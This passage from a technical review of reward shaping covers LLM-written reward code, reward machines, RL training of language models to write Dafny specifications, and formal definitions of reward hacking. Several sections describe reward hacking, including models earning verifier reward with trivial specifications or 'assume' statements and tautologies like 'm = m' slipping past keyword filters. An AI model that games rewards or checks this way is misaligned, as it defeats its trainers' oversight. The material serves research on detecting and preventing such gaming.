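The discount factor was 0.99. Suppose that the goal is worth 1 and that three quarters of the agent's steps are forward steps, so the bonus averages 0.015 per step. If the agent reaches the goal on step 30, it earns about 0.39 in bonuses and 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.75 for the goal, or 1.14 in total. If it circles for n steps instead, it earns

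1.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

which exceeds 1.14 after about 142 steps. In a long enough episode, the best policy is to keep walking. This is the simulated cyclist's fault in a simpler form, because here the agent earns the bonus whichever way it goes.

A one-time bonus can't accumulate like this. If the function adds 0.2 the first time the agent picks up the key and records the pickup, later pickups earn nothing. But the bonus can still change which run has the higher return. If the door is already open, going straight to the goal in 20 steps earns 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83, while fetching the useless key on step 10 and reaching the goal on step 40 earns 0.2 × 0.99⁹ + 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.86. The paper acknowledges that its generated rewards are not potential-based shaping, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

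A second program combined one-time and repeated bonuses. It gave 0.2 once for getting the key and 0.25 once for opening the door, plus 0.01 for each step on which the agent had the key and the door was still shut. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting at the door earns up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. If the goal is ten steps beyond the door, opening it is worth 0.25 + 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 1.15, so the best policy still finishes the task. But an agent that has never reached the goal has only experienced that opening the door earns 0.25 and stops the repeated bonus, which is worth up to 1. In the trial run, the agent succeeded in 29% of episodes with this program. The language model then removed the repeated bonus and made further changes, and the success rate with the final version was 99%.

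### An alarm for high reward with low success

After each trial run, a program checks for signs of trouble and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the model's next prompt. The main warning appears when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, because an agent that earns a lot of reward while completing few tasks may be exploiting the shaping.

By these thresholds, the alarm would have missed the fault in the second program, because 29% is above the limit. The model also had help from a fixed list of common faults in every revision prompt, whose first item was an instruction not to add bonuses at every step.

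The alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose the key and the door each earn a one-time bonus of 0.5, and the agent has learned to open the door but has not yet found the goal. Its average reward is 1 and its success rate is 0, so the alarm goes off even though the agent has learned most of the task. The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten can trigger the alarm without changing the best policy.

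Wang and colleagues suspect that such false alarms did harm on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% when they switched this alarm off. But the comparison used only three seeds, and differences this large can arise by chance. In the same test, success fell from 71% to 18% when they switched off a different alarm, for stalled learning, which could never have gone off because it needs more than 1,000 trial episodes and the trials had only 500.

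The evidence is clearer for simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 alongside a reward of about 2,000. This set off the alarm after every trial, which led the model to remove useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the alarm with a check on whether the reward was rising or falling during the trial. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' performance.

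### Controls that weaken the claim

The jump from 58.3% to 97.6% could have several causes besides the diagnosis of faults. The model had more attempts and a more informative prompt, and the agents trained for up to 4,500 episodes in total instead of 3,000. The researchers tested these explanations separately.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot code | 58.3% | 31.2% |
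| One-shot code, 4,500 episodes of training | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revisions after seeing only the trial's results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revisions with results and the fixed list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revisions with results, list and alarms | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training made no difference on DoorKey-8×8, but on KeyCorridor it accounts for about 24 points of the 55-point gap between one-shot and revised code. The fixed list of faults seems to matter a good deal on KeyCorridor, because success was only 11.5% with neither the list nor the alarms. Adding the alarms to the list raised success by 10 and 16 points, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

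The 86.7% figure is uncertain. When the researchers reran the standard method on KeyCorridor for other tests, with three to five seeds each time, its average success rate ranged from 35% to 71%.

In the strictest test, the model had the full description of the environment and the list of faults from the start. Each revised program started from the same one-shot code as its comparison. The test covered three language models and two tasks, with ten seeds each.

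| Model | Task | One-shot | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six comparisons was significant after a correction for the chance that one of them would look significant by luck. Revision may still help, since five of the six averages rose and ten seeds are too few to detect a moderate effect when results vary this much. But a good prompt may provide much of the benefit before any revision. In a rival method, Haiku wrote two programs, a short trial of each identified the better one, and Haiku then wrote two revisions using the trial results but not alarms. Agents trained fully on the best program averaged 98.4% and 61.7%.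 Both averages are higher than those for diagnosed revision with the same number of model calls and training episodes, but these differences could also be due to chance.

### Testing rewards while the agent is still weak

A trial run of a new reward starts with an untrained agent, which may not show whether the reward is good. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly with a different candidate reward, and comparing the copies on the task itself. The reward rankings were unreliable when the agent was weak, and the best reward sometimes changed as the agent improved.

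Wu and colleagues ran their main test on a robot manipulation task called FrankaCabinet, with rewards they had structured in advance. Agents trained throughout on a reward close to the task itself ended with an average success score of 0.022. Agents that started with a denser reward and switched after a short warm-up ended at 0.163, but those with a warm-up twice as long reached only 0.089. With candidate rewards written by language models, the same short warm-up raised the average peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 in one set but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in another. Each average came from eight seeds. Wu and colleagues caution that no fixed schedule is best for every set of rewards.

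The problem may also affect the MiniGrid trials. On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 40% in trials of 500 episodes and 100% in trials of 800 episodes, with only three seeds for each length.

Another approach is to limit the damage if the model's judgement is wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that Eureka and Text2Reward, two earlier systems in which language models write reward code, do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It proposes using the model's feedback as a potential, because potential-based shaping does provide this guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a model that also interprets images.

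### A reward machine instead of free code

A language model can also write a reward machine, which restricts the kinds of reward it can produce. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to write three things for each task:

- a reward machine, as a list of states, transitions and rewards;
- a labelling function in Python for each event, such as "the agent has the key";
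- a short instruction in English for each state, such as "pick up a blue key".

A second copy of the model criticises the draft, the first revises it, and a person can also check the result. During training, the agent receives the environment's reward plus the machine's. Another program converts the instruction for the current state into a list of numbers that forms part of the agent's input. These numbers indicate the agent's stage in the task. Similar instructions in different tasks get similar numbers, so the agent can reuse what it has learned.

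The machine for DoorKey has four states and four rewards.

| Event | Change of state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the key | Start to key held | 0.2 |
| Agent no longer has the key | Key held to start | −0.2 |
| Door is open | Key held to door open | 0.3 |
| Agent is at the goal | Door open to done | 1.0 |

DQN agents with these machines learned DoorKey on several grid sizes. They also earned close to the maximum reward on KeyCorridor and two other long tasks. A DQN without a machine, a DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting as the agent made no progress on those three tasks. In a world modelled on Minecraft, a PPO agent with a machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. The averages come from three seeds.

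In the study by Wang and colleagues, every method had a success rate below 1% on BlockedUnlockPickup, one of the long tasks. This doesn't show that reward machines are better than free-form code, because the two studies used different learning algorithms and Creus Castanver and colleagues trained for 10 million steps instead of 3,000 episodes.

In a separate test, a single agent learned up to ten tasks at once. It did well only when it had both the machine's rewards and the instructions. An agent trained on two tasks could complete a new task made of familiar parts without more training.

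### What the automaton form excludes

GPT-4o had to use a format in which only the state changes listed in the machine carry a reward, and none of the printed machines rewards the agent for staying in the same state. Such a machine can't give 0.02 for every forward step or 0.01 for every step with the key, which rules out the kind of flooding found in the MiniGrid programs.

It does not rule out loops between states. In DoorKey, the penalty for dropping the key prevents a loop in which the agent repeatedly picks up the key and drops it. With γ = 0.99, repeating this loop forever earns 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99² − …, or about 0.10, which is less than the 0.2 for picking up the key and keeping it. Without the penalty, the loop would earn about 10, ten times the reward for the goal.

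The machine for robot arms in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, contains a loop of this kind. The arm earns 0.2 for getting near an object and 0.4 for grasping it. The penalty for letting go is only 0.4, and letting go returns the machine to its start, so the arm can repeat the sequence and gain 0.2 each round. If a round took three steps, repeating it forever would earn about 6.9. Completing the task earns at most 2.9 from the machine, not counting the environment's own reward. A ten-step loop would earn only about 2.3, so whether the loop is worthwhile depends on how fast the gripper works. Raising the penalty for letting go to 0.6 would remove the gain.

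Agents trained with the machine did better than agents without it on most of the tasks, so the loop evidently did not prevent learning. But the critic's instructions include checking that rewards do not allow reward hacking, and the loop is still in the published machine. Creus Castanver and colleagues state that their rewards preserve the best policy if the machine is well designed, but a machine with this loop is not well designed.

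The list format makes some mistakes easy to find. In the printed machine for the diamond task, the rewards for stone, iron and the diamond are assigned to transitions from the start state that the machine doesn't have, so only wood would earn a reward. The agents learned the whole sequence, so the training program probably used a correct version. A simple program could catch this error by checking that every reward belongs to a listed transition, but no such check exists for free-form code.

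### Wrong tasks and wrong labels

The machine for KeyCorridor is well formed but describes the wrong task, because it ends when the agent opens the red door, and the agent still has to reach the goal beyond it. The environment's own reward covers this last step in these experiments, but an agent trained on the machine's reward alone would get no reward for going through the door. The machine also identifies the doors by colour, so on a map without a purple door it would never leave its first state.

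Creus Castanver and colleagues had open models write machines, labels and instructions for 1,000 other tasks, and larger models made fewer errors. But another language model judged the output, and it could miss the same mistakes as the models that wrote it. A more direct test would be to train agents on each machine and measure how often they complete the task.

Labels can also fail to capture what the designer meant. In BlockedUnlockPickup, a ball blocks the door, and the first stage should reward the agent for moving it away, but the label only checks whether the agent is holding a ball. An agent that picks up the ball and puts it back in the same place earns the 0.2 and moves on to the next stage with the door still blocked.

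The labelling functions in *ARM-FM* read facts such as the agent's position directly from the simulator, which a robot with a camera can't do. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the machine and a vision-language model to read the labels from images. Because the vision-language model makes mistakes, the program keeps a probability for each state of the machine, as in the office with noisy sensors. It also uses a description of the environment's physical rules, so if a drawer must be unlocked before it opens, a false report of an open drawer can't move the machine straight to its final state.

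Parac, Ardon and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods that take rewards from vision-language models, in a grid world, a robot task and a 3D collection task. The method still needs correct labels for a sample of runs, to estimate how often the vision model errs. Its probabilities account only for uncertainty about which stage the agent has reached, and cannot correct a machine that describes the wrong task.

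## Language models trained to write program specifications

The reward machine that GPT-4o wrote for KeyCorridor described the wrong task, and the training program had no exact way to detect the error. Program specifications are easier to check, because software called a verifier can prove that a program satisfies them. Several research groups have used the verifier's result as a reward for training language models. A model that writes its own specifications can exploit this reward by making them so weak that any program satisfies them.

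### Conditions on a three-line program

This program takes two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger:

```
m := a
if b > m then m := b
return m
```

A specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs for which the program has to work, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. A program that divides by b would need the precondition "b is not 0", but a program that sets m to the larger of a and b works for all numbers and needs no precondition. A first attempt at its postcondition is "m ≥ a and m ≥ b".

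The verifier can't try every allowed input, so it has to show from the code that the postcondition holds for all of them. If b > a, the second line sets m to b, which is larger than a. Otherwise m stays equal to a, which is at least b. The postcondition holds in both cases, so the program verifies. Most of this research uses the programming language Dafny, whose verifier turns such arguments into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Programs with loops usually need extra annotations, such as loop invariants, which are facts that hold before and after each pass through the loop.

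This postcondition is true of the program but does not describe it fully. For the inputs 3 and 5, the program can only return 5, but the postcondition also allows 6 or 100. Adding "and m is either a or b" rules these out. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. The verifier checks only soundness. The postcondition "true" ("ensures true" in Dafny) allows every output, so it verifies for any program. The precondition "false" has the same effect because it excludes every input.

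Incomplete specifications make larger programs harder to verify. When other code calls this program, the verifier uses only the specification, not the program's three lines. If the specification allows the program to return 100, the verifier can't prove that the calling code gets back one of the two numbers it passed in.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

Suppose a model earns 1 if its answer verifies and 0 if not. GRPO learns from a group of answers only if their rewards differ. If each of K answers verifies with probability p, the chance of this is

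1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

as Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, points out. With eight answers, that is 94% for p = 0.3 but only 8% for p = 0.01. Before reinforcement learning, the smallest model in the SpecRL experiments verified just 1.2% of its answers on the main test set.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this pass-or-fail reward with partial credit. The model receives a fixed specification and writes the code and the proof annotations. The verifier splits the proof into obligations, smaller facts that it has to prove separately, and reports which ones failed. The model earns between 0 and 1 for the weighted share of obligations proved, plus 2 for a complete proof. The training program counts the obligations in advance, so the model can't raise its share by adding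 easy ones, such as the loop invariant "true".

The table shows how many test problems their largest model, with 35 billion parameters, solved after each kind of training.

| Reward | Code and annotations | Annotations only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Pass or fail | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Partial credit | 93.5% | 76.7% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap in the first column to groups in which every attempt fails, where only partial credit gives a signal. However, the model started at nearly the same average success rate on both tasks, so that average rate can't explain why partial credit helped so much more on one of them. The figures for both rewards are also somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever checkpoint did best on the test problems.

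### The reward in SpecRL

In SpecRL, the model receives a finished program and has to write the specification as well as the annotations. Its reward has four stages, and an answer that fails one stage can't earn anything from the later ones:

- 0.05 if the training program can extract Dafny code from the answer;
- 0.15 if the code compiles;
- 0.30 if it verifies;
- up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

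Huang and colleagues prepare the wrong outputs before training. A language model generates inputs, and the program runs on them to produce the correct outputs. The language model then generates wrong outputs that a weak specification might allow. By default, it generates three for each of five inputs.

For the three-line program with inputs 3 and 5, suppose the wrong outputs are 3, 4, 8 and 100. The table shows the reward each of four postconditions would earn from the stages alone.

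| Postcondition | Verifies | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| m > a and m ≥ b | No | Not tested | 0.20 |
| true | Yes | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| m ≥ a and m ≥ b | Yes | 2 of 4 | 0.75 |
| m ≥ a and m ≥ b, and m is either a or b | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

An answer earns each stage only once, so these rewards can't build up like the repeated bonuses in the MiniGrid programs.

### The empty condition

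The first postcondition in the table has > where it needs ≥, so it earns less reward than the empty condition "true". A complete specification still earns the most, but a model that usually fails can earn more by writing empty ones. If its serious attempts always compile, verify with probability p, and reject every wrong output when they verify, their average reward is p + 0.2(1 − p). This exceeds the 0.5 for an empty specification only if p is above 0.375. If the verified attempts reject only a quarter of the wrong outputs, p has to be above 0.71. The largest SpecRL model started at about 5% on the main test set, although its training programs were shorter.

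Huang and colleagues call this a local optimum, and they expect that a model caught in it would need many updates to rediscover useful specifications. They added two safeguards that set the whole reward to 0. One applies to answers that change the program's code or contain an "assume" statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. The other applies to trivial conditions such as "ensures true" and "requires false", so a trivial condition earns less than a serious attempt that compiles but fails.

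A filter that looked only for those wordings would miss "m = m", which is also always true. *AuXSpec* (2026), which also trains models to write specifications using staged rewards, has a judge that classifies each specification and can label it tautological. But a condition can rule out very little without being a tautology. With inputs 3 and 5, "m ≥ a" allows all four wrong outputs, yet it earns 0.50 and still scores higher than the failed attempt. Only the fourth stage rewards the model for improving on it.

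Partial credit can also create shortcuts. *AuXSpec* rewards models for tests that run and pass, and a test that merely checks "true" would earn this credit. The training program therefore counts only tests that call something the model has defined.

Ma and colleagues use negative rewards instead. An answer that alters the given specification loses 1 point and the bonus for a complete proof, so it can't score above 0, the lowest score for an honest attempt. An answer that assumes what it should prove loses 3 points, so it scores lower than submitting nothing.

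### Results and missing evidence

Huang and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used 4,389 programs translated from Python for training and another 274 to choose the best checkpoint. The full collection had 15,906 valid programs, but the software could build working tests for only these 4,663.

The first baseline was each model's starting version, which had already learned to imitate annotated programs. The second baseline kept SpecRL's first three stages but made the fourth all-or-nothing. The model earned the fourth stage's reward only if the verifier could prove its specification at least as strong as a reference. This follows *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025). The main test used 232 longer programs based on contest problems. The table gives the averages for single answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

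| Measure | Imitation only | Reference-based reward | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 67.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Verifies | 5.4% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| At least as strong as the reference | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

SpecRL nearly doubled the share of answers that verified, but about nine in ten still failed. The third row apparently includes specifications that failed verification, and a false specification can reject wrong outputs as easily as a true one. The last row is a more independent check because SpecRL's reward did not include comparison with the reference. SpecRL's specifications also rejected more wrong outputs than those of either baseline at the three smaller model sizes.

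The two rewards led to different specifications for a program that searches a list for a name and reports whether it found it. The reference specification covers only the case where the program reports a match, so it rejects 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained with the reference-based reward added a condition for a match in the first position. Its specification earned full reward but rejected only 5 of the 8 wrong outputs. The SpecRL model could still earn more reward at that point, and its specification covered every position and rejected all 8.

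The researchers then removed one stage at a time from the reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the wrong outputs, the rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1%, and fewer answers verified. Without the verification stage, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but fewer answers verified than before reinforcement learning. This can happen because the postcondition "false", which rejects every wrong output along with the right one, would receive the full reward from the three remaining stages.

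The two safeguards were not tested this way, so nobody has measured how much exploitation they prevent. In *Re:Form*, when the reward covered only syntax and verification, the model's outputs passed verification more often but its specifications became weaker, because it left out clauses it couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones. Adding the reference-based reward stopped the decline but slightly lowered the verification rate. The SpecRL model trained without wrong outputs had a reward similar to the syntax-and-verification one, yet its rejection rate stayed above its starting value of 17.8%. The safeguards may explain the difference if that run kept them, but the two studies used different models and measures.

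Preparing the wrong outputs for SpecRL's three sets of programs cost about $250. Training the four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours on RTX 4090 cards, and calculating rewards took up nearly half of each training step. Verification accounted for 54% of Dafny's running time in the reward calculation, and checking the wrong outputs accounted for 28%.

### The written condition and the intended one

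In the automaton tasks, a designer wrote the formula, and the agent could exploit the shaped reward or mistakes in the labels. A verifier needs no sensors or labels, and its proof covers every allowed input. However, it proves only that the program meets the written condition, which may not be the one people intended.

Tan's experiments show that this gap remains when the model can't change the specification. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote code for 618 programming tasks and earned a reward of 1 if the code verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it altered the specification. On 265 other tasks, its average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which means that between 53% and 58% of its answers verified at that peak.

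Tan then read the answers to five of those tasks. One specification required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0 every time. Another included a function that computed the answer, and the model just called it. Five tasks are too few to show how common this was, but *ExVerus* (2026) also reports that many machine-generated verification tasks had conditions that made them trivial, and kept only 67 after screening them with a language model.

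Tan used a language model to remove tasks with unfaithful, revealing or very easy specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334. Training on these raised the average reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it then fell to 0.097. Removing the shortcuts made the reward a better measure of the intended task, but also rarer. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, with its share of verified tasks rising from 5.4% to 31.1%. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 successes verified on the first attempt, so few came from repairing a failed answer.

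SpecRL's wrong outputs help make a specification match the code, but the code itself may be wrong. If a programmer had typed < instead of > in the second line of the example, the program would return 3 for the inputs 3 and 5. SpecRL could then include 5 among the wrong outputs, and a specification that requires the smaller number would earn the highest reward.

Finding such errors requires a check that doesn't depend on the specification. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had their model fix faults in real Python projects and also prove the correctness of a smaller program that captured the required behaviour. The verifier checked only the smaller program. After training, the model completed up to 89.9% of the proofs, but at most 72.5% of its fixes passed the projects' own tests, which it had never seen.

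## When a shaped reward counts as exploitable, and what guards against it

In most of these cases, an agent could earn more training reward while doing less of the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally by comparing two reward functions in the same environment. The proxy reward trains the agent, and the true reward measures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward.

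On the flag task, the progress reward is the proxy and the completion reward is the true reward. Switching from the finishing route to the blue-only route raises the progress return from 0.34 to 0.39 but lowers the completion return from 0.135 to 0, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Switching from the yellow route to the blue-only route would not make the pair hackable, because the completion return is 0 on both routes.

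### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot's and owner's rewards form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner.

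That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a reward of 0 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing earns a higher reward, 0.5 on average, but is worth only 0.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule in environments with finitely many states and actions. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, two reward functions are hackable unless

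- they rank all policies in the same order, or
- at least one of them gives every policy the same expected return.

The proof writes the expected return as a sum over state-action pairs, with each pair's reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. Small policy changes can shift these visit counts in every direction the environment allows. Unless the two returns increase in exactly the same directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

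The theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies does not avoid its conclusion. It holds for the set of all nearly deterministic policies as well.

On a finite list of policies, two rewards can be unhackable even if they rank the policies differently. With γ = 1, the blue-only, finishing and yellow routes have progress returns of 1, 2 and 0 and completion returns of 0, 1 and 0, so no move between them raises one return and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite list of policies, some other reward is unhackable with it without being constant or ranking the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always lie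 on a line, and a second reward can only rank the two in the same order, reverse them or tie them.

### Why potential-based shaping is an exception

Potential-based shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it keeps all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if a designer could turn one into the other by some combination of three changes:

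- potential-based shaping;
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

If the agent can complete the task, any other progress reward that distinguishes between policies is therefore hackable. If it can't, the completion return is 0 for every policy, so nothing can lower it. This fits the flag map where a wall blocks the orange flag, since taking only the blue flag there is not exploitation.

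*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) checks an added reward term by treating it as the whole reward. If one policy then earns more than another, adding the term changes the best policy for at least one task. The bonus for forward steps in MiniGrid fails this check.

A reward can be hackable even if the policy that maximizes it is the intended one. On the flag task, adding the completion reward to the progress reward gives the finishing route the highest return of the three. But a policy that takes the finishing route half the time and otherwise touches yellow earns 0.24, less than the 0.39 for the blue-only route. An agent that switches from this policy to the blue-only route increases its shaped return, while its completion rate falls from 50% to 0%.

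Whether training leads to such a move depends on the algorithm and on chance. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking and that their definition may be too strict. It compares policies that no agent would encounter, such as one that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which training on a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

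### Three faults that look alike

When a trained agent disappoints, there are three places to look:

- The reward may be wrong, so that the policy with the highest return does not complete the task. The progress reward on the flag task has this fault.
- Learning may have stopped too early, at a policy worse than the best one. The MiniGrid agent that waited at the door had a reward under which opening it was better.
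- The specification may be wrong, so that the agent completes the task as written but not as intended. The reward machine for KeyCorridor, which ended at the red door, is an example.

To tell them apart, the designer needs the agent's completion rate and a judgement that does not depend on the specification, such as one made by a person watching the runs. If the agent completes the task and the person is still dissatisfied, the specification is at fault.

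If the agent seldom completes the task, the designer should find some policy that does, such as a script or a human demonstration, and calculate its shaped return with the same discount factor and time limit. A return above the learned policy's means that the agent has not yet found the best policy. This was true of the MiniGrid agent at the door, so learning was at fault there. (A third policy that earns even more without finishing could still exist.)

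If the successful script earns a lower shaped return than the failing learned policy, the reward ranks this failure above this success, as on the flag task. A faster script might earn more than the learned policy, so the designer can also continue training from the successful policy. If its completion rate falls while its shaped return rises, the reward is probably wrong. In a small environment, the designer can use value iteration on the product to find the policy with the highest shaped return and check whether it completes the task.

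The comparison should take place in the environment where the agent will work. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem, that a simulator with wrong transition probabilities will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order unless its errors leave the whole order unchanged or it gives every policy the same return. The possible difference in return between the misranked policies grows with the discount factor γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in the probability that an action leads to any given set of next states, the difference can be up to about 100δ for γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ for γ = 0.99.

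### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment that makes exploitation easy to measure. A robot has 40 steps on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and take it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's reward is the increase in that count. The true reward, which the robot never receives, is 1 for each unit delivered to the bin.

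Osei first compared two handwritten policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, which gave a final sensor count of 24, the maximum, and delivered nothing. The other used the bin, had an average final count of 23.9, and delivered 3.6 units. Although the counts are nearly equal, covering earns more discounted reward at γ = 0.95 because skipping the trip to the bin brings the next reward sooner.

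Osei then trained a DQN for 500 episodes on the sensor reward, with potential-based shaping to guide it towards dirt and the bin. In its final run, the robot covered two units of dirt and delivered none. The reward is wrong if the specification is "put all the dirt in the bin", but the specification itself would be wrong if it were "make every cell look clean", because covering the dirt would satisfy it. The DQN also hadn't finished learning, since the handwritten policy covered all four units.

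To correct this, Osei subtracted 2 from the reward each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 if a run ended with the robot still carrying some. A second agent trained with this penalty for 800 episodes, with half of each training batch drawn from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning. In its final run, it delivered two units of dirt and covered none.

The two penalised events account for the entire gap between the sensor and the true reward. Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so in every run

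rise in the count = deliveries + penalised events.

Ignoring shaping and discounting, the second agent's return was therefore deliveries + events − 2 × events, or deliveries − events, so covering dirt no longer helped.

Discounting weakens the penalty for carrying. A robot that picks up dirt on step 10 earns 1 immediately and loses 2 on step 40, but at the time of the pickup that loss is discounted to 2 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.43. Delivering the dirt is still better, but after discounting, keeping it earns more than never picking it up. The robot also can't tell when the penalty is near, because its input doesn't include the time. Osei says the final policy abandoned no dirt, but the paper reports one penalised event and no covering, so the robot was still carrying a unit at the end.

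The experiment doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself, because the second agent also had demonstrations and 300 more episodes. The demonstrations seem to have been essential, because in an earlier version new experience overwrote them in the program's memory, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first agent. The results also come from one layout and one final run per agent. The first agent's final count of 23 implies a rise of 3, but the paper reports 2.

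Osei also proposes, but did not test, a hard limit of K penalised events per run, which the program enforces by ending the run or blocking actions. Deliveries are then at least the rise in the count minus K in every run, not just on average. The limit would prevent the robot from hiding dirt, but a robot that does nothing also satisfies it.

### What each safeguard can stop

The table compares five common safeguards.

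| Safeguard | Wrong reward | Learning stops too early | Wrong specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking completion separately | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Paying each stage once | Stops loops only | Removes some traps | No effect |
| Potential-based form | Prevents it | No guarantee | No effect |
| Withdrawing the shaping | Corrects it if some runs still succeed | Little effect | No effect |
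| Hard constraints | Block known exploits | Remove known traps | Help only if someone has noticed the gap |

Tracking completion takes little effort and helps the designer choose which version of the policy to keep, since completion can rise and then collapse while the shaped return keeps rising. But detecting rare successes takes many test runs. A policy that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 runs in a row. An alarm that compares reward with completion, like the one in the MiniGrid study, also needs a sensible threshold.

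Rewarding each stage only once, as CyclER does within each lap, limits what an agent can earn without finishing. That alone is not enough. In the flag task, the robot can't collect any progress reward twice, but the reward still ranks the routes in the wrong order. The limit does let the designer choose a final reward large enough to outweigh what the agent can earn without finishing. A robot that stops at one flag earns at most 1. If another policy reliably finishes by step 20, a reward above 1/0.9¹⁹ ≈ 7.4 for the last flag makes finishing better wherever the flags are. If that policy succeeds only a tenth of the time, the reward has to be above 74.

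The potential-based form gives the strongest guarantee about the reward, but only if the potential is 0 wherever a run can end. When it is not, *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that two policies keep their order if the gap between their true returns is larger than the gap between their average remainders. The remainder after H steps is γᴴΦ(last state). Osei's potential is not 0 at step 40. A robot with empty hands can be up to eight cells from the nearest dirt, so with Osei's scale of 0.2 the remainder can reach 0.95⁴⁰ × 1.6 ≈ 0.2. That is more than the robot earns for removing a unit of dirt in the last eight steps.

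Another option is to train with shaping first and then switch to the completion reward alone. The final reward is then correct, but the agent can only learn from it if some runs still succeed. A robot that has settled on the blue-only route would receive 0 in every run after the switch, so a policy-gradient algorithm would leave its policy unchanged. The timing of the switch also matters. In the FrankaCabinet experiment, doubling the warm-up with a dense reward roughly halved the final score.

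Hard constraints work on exploits the designer already knows about. In the flag task, blocking every step onto the yellow flag removes the yellow route, but the blue-only route still scores higher than the one that finishes the task. In theory, blocking an action creates a new environment, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies there too if the agent still has choices. A badly chosen constraint can also block the best policy, as happened in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with imperfect advice.

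### Preparing for the worst true reward

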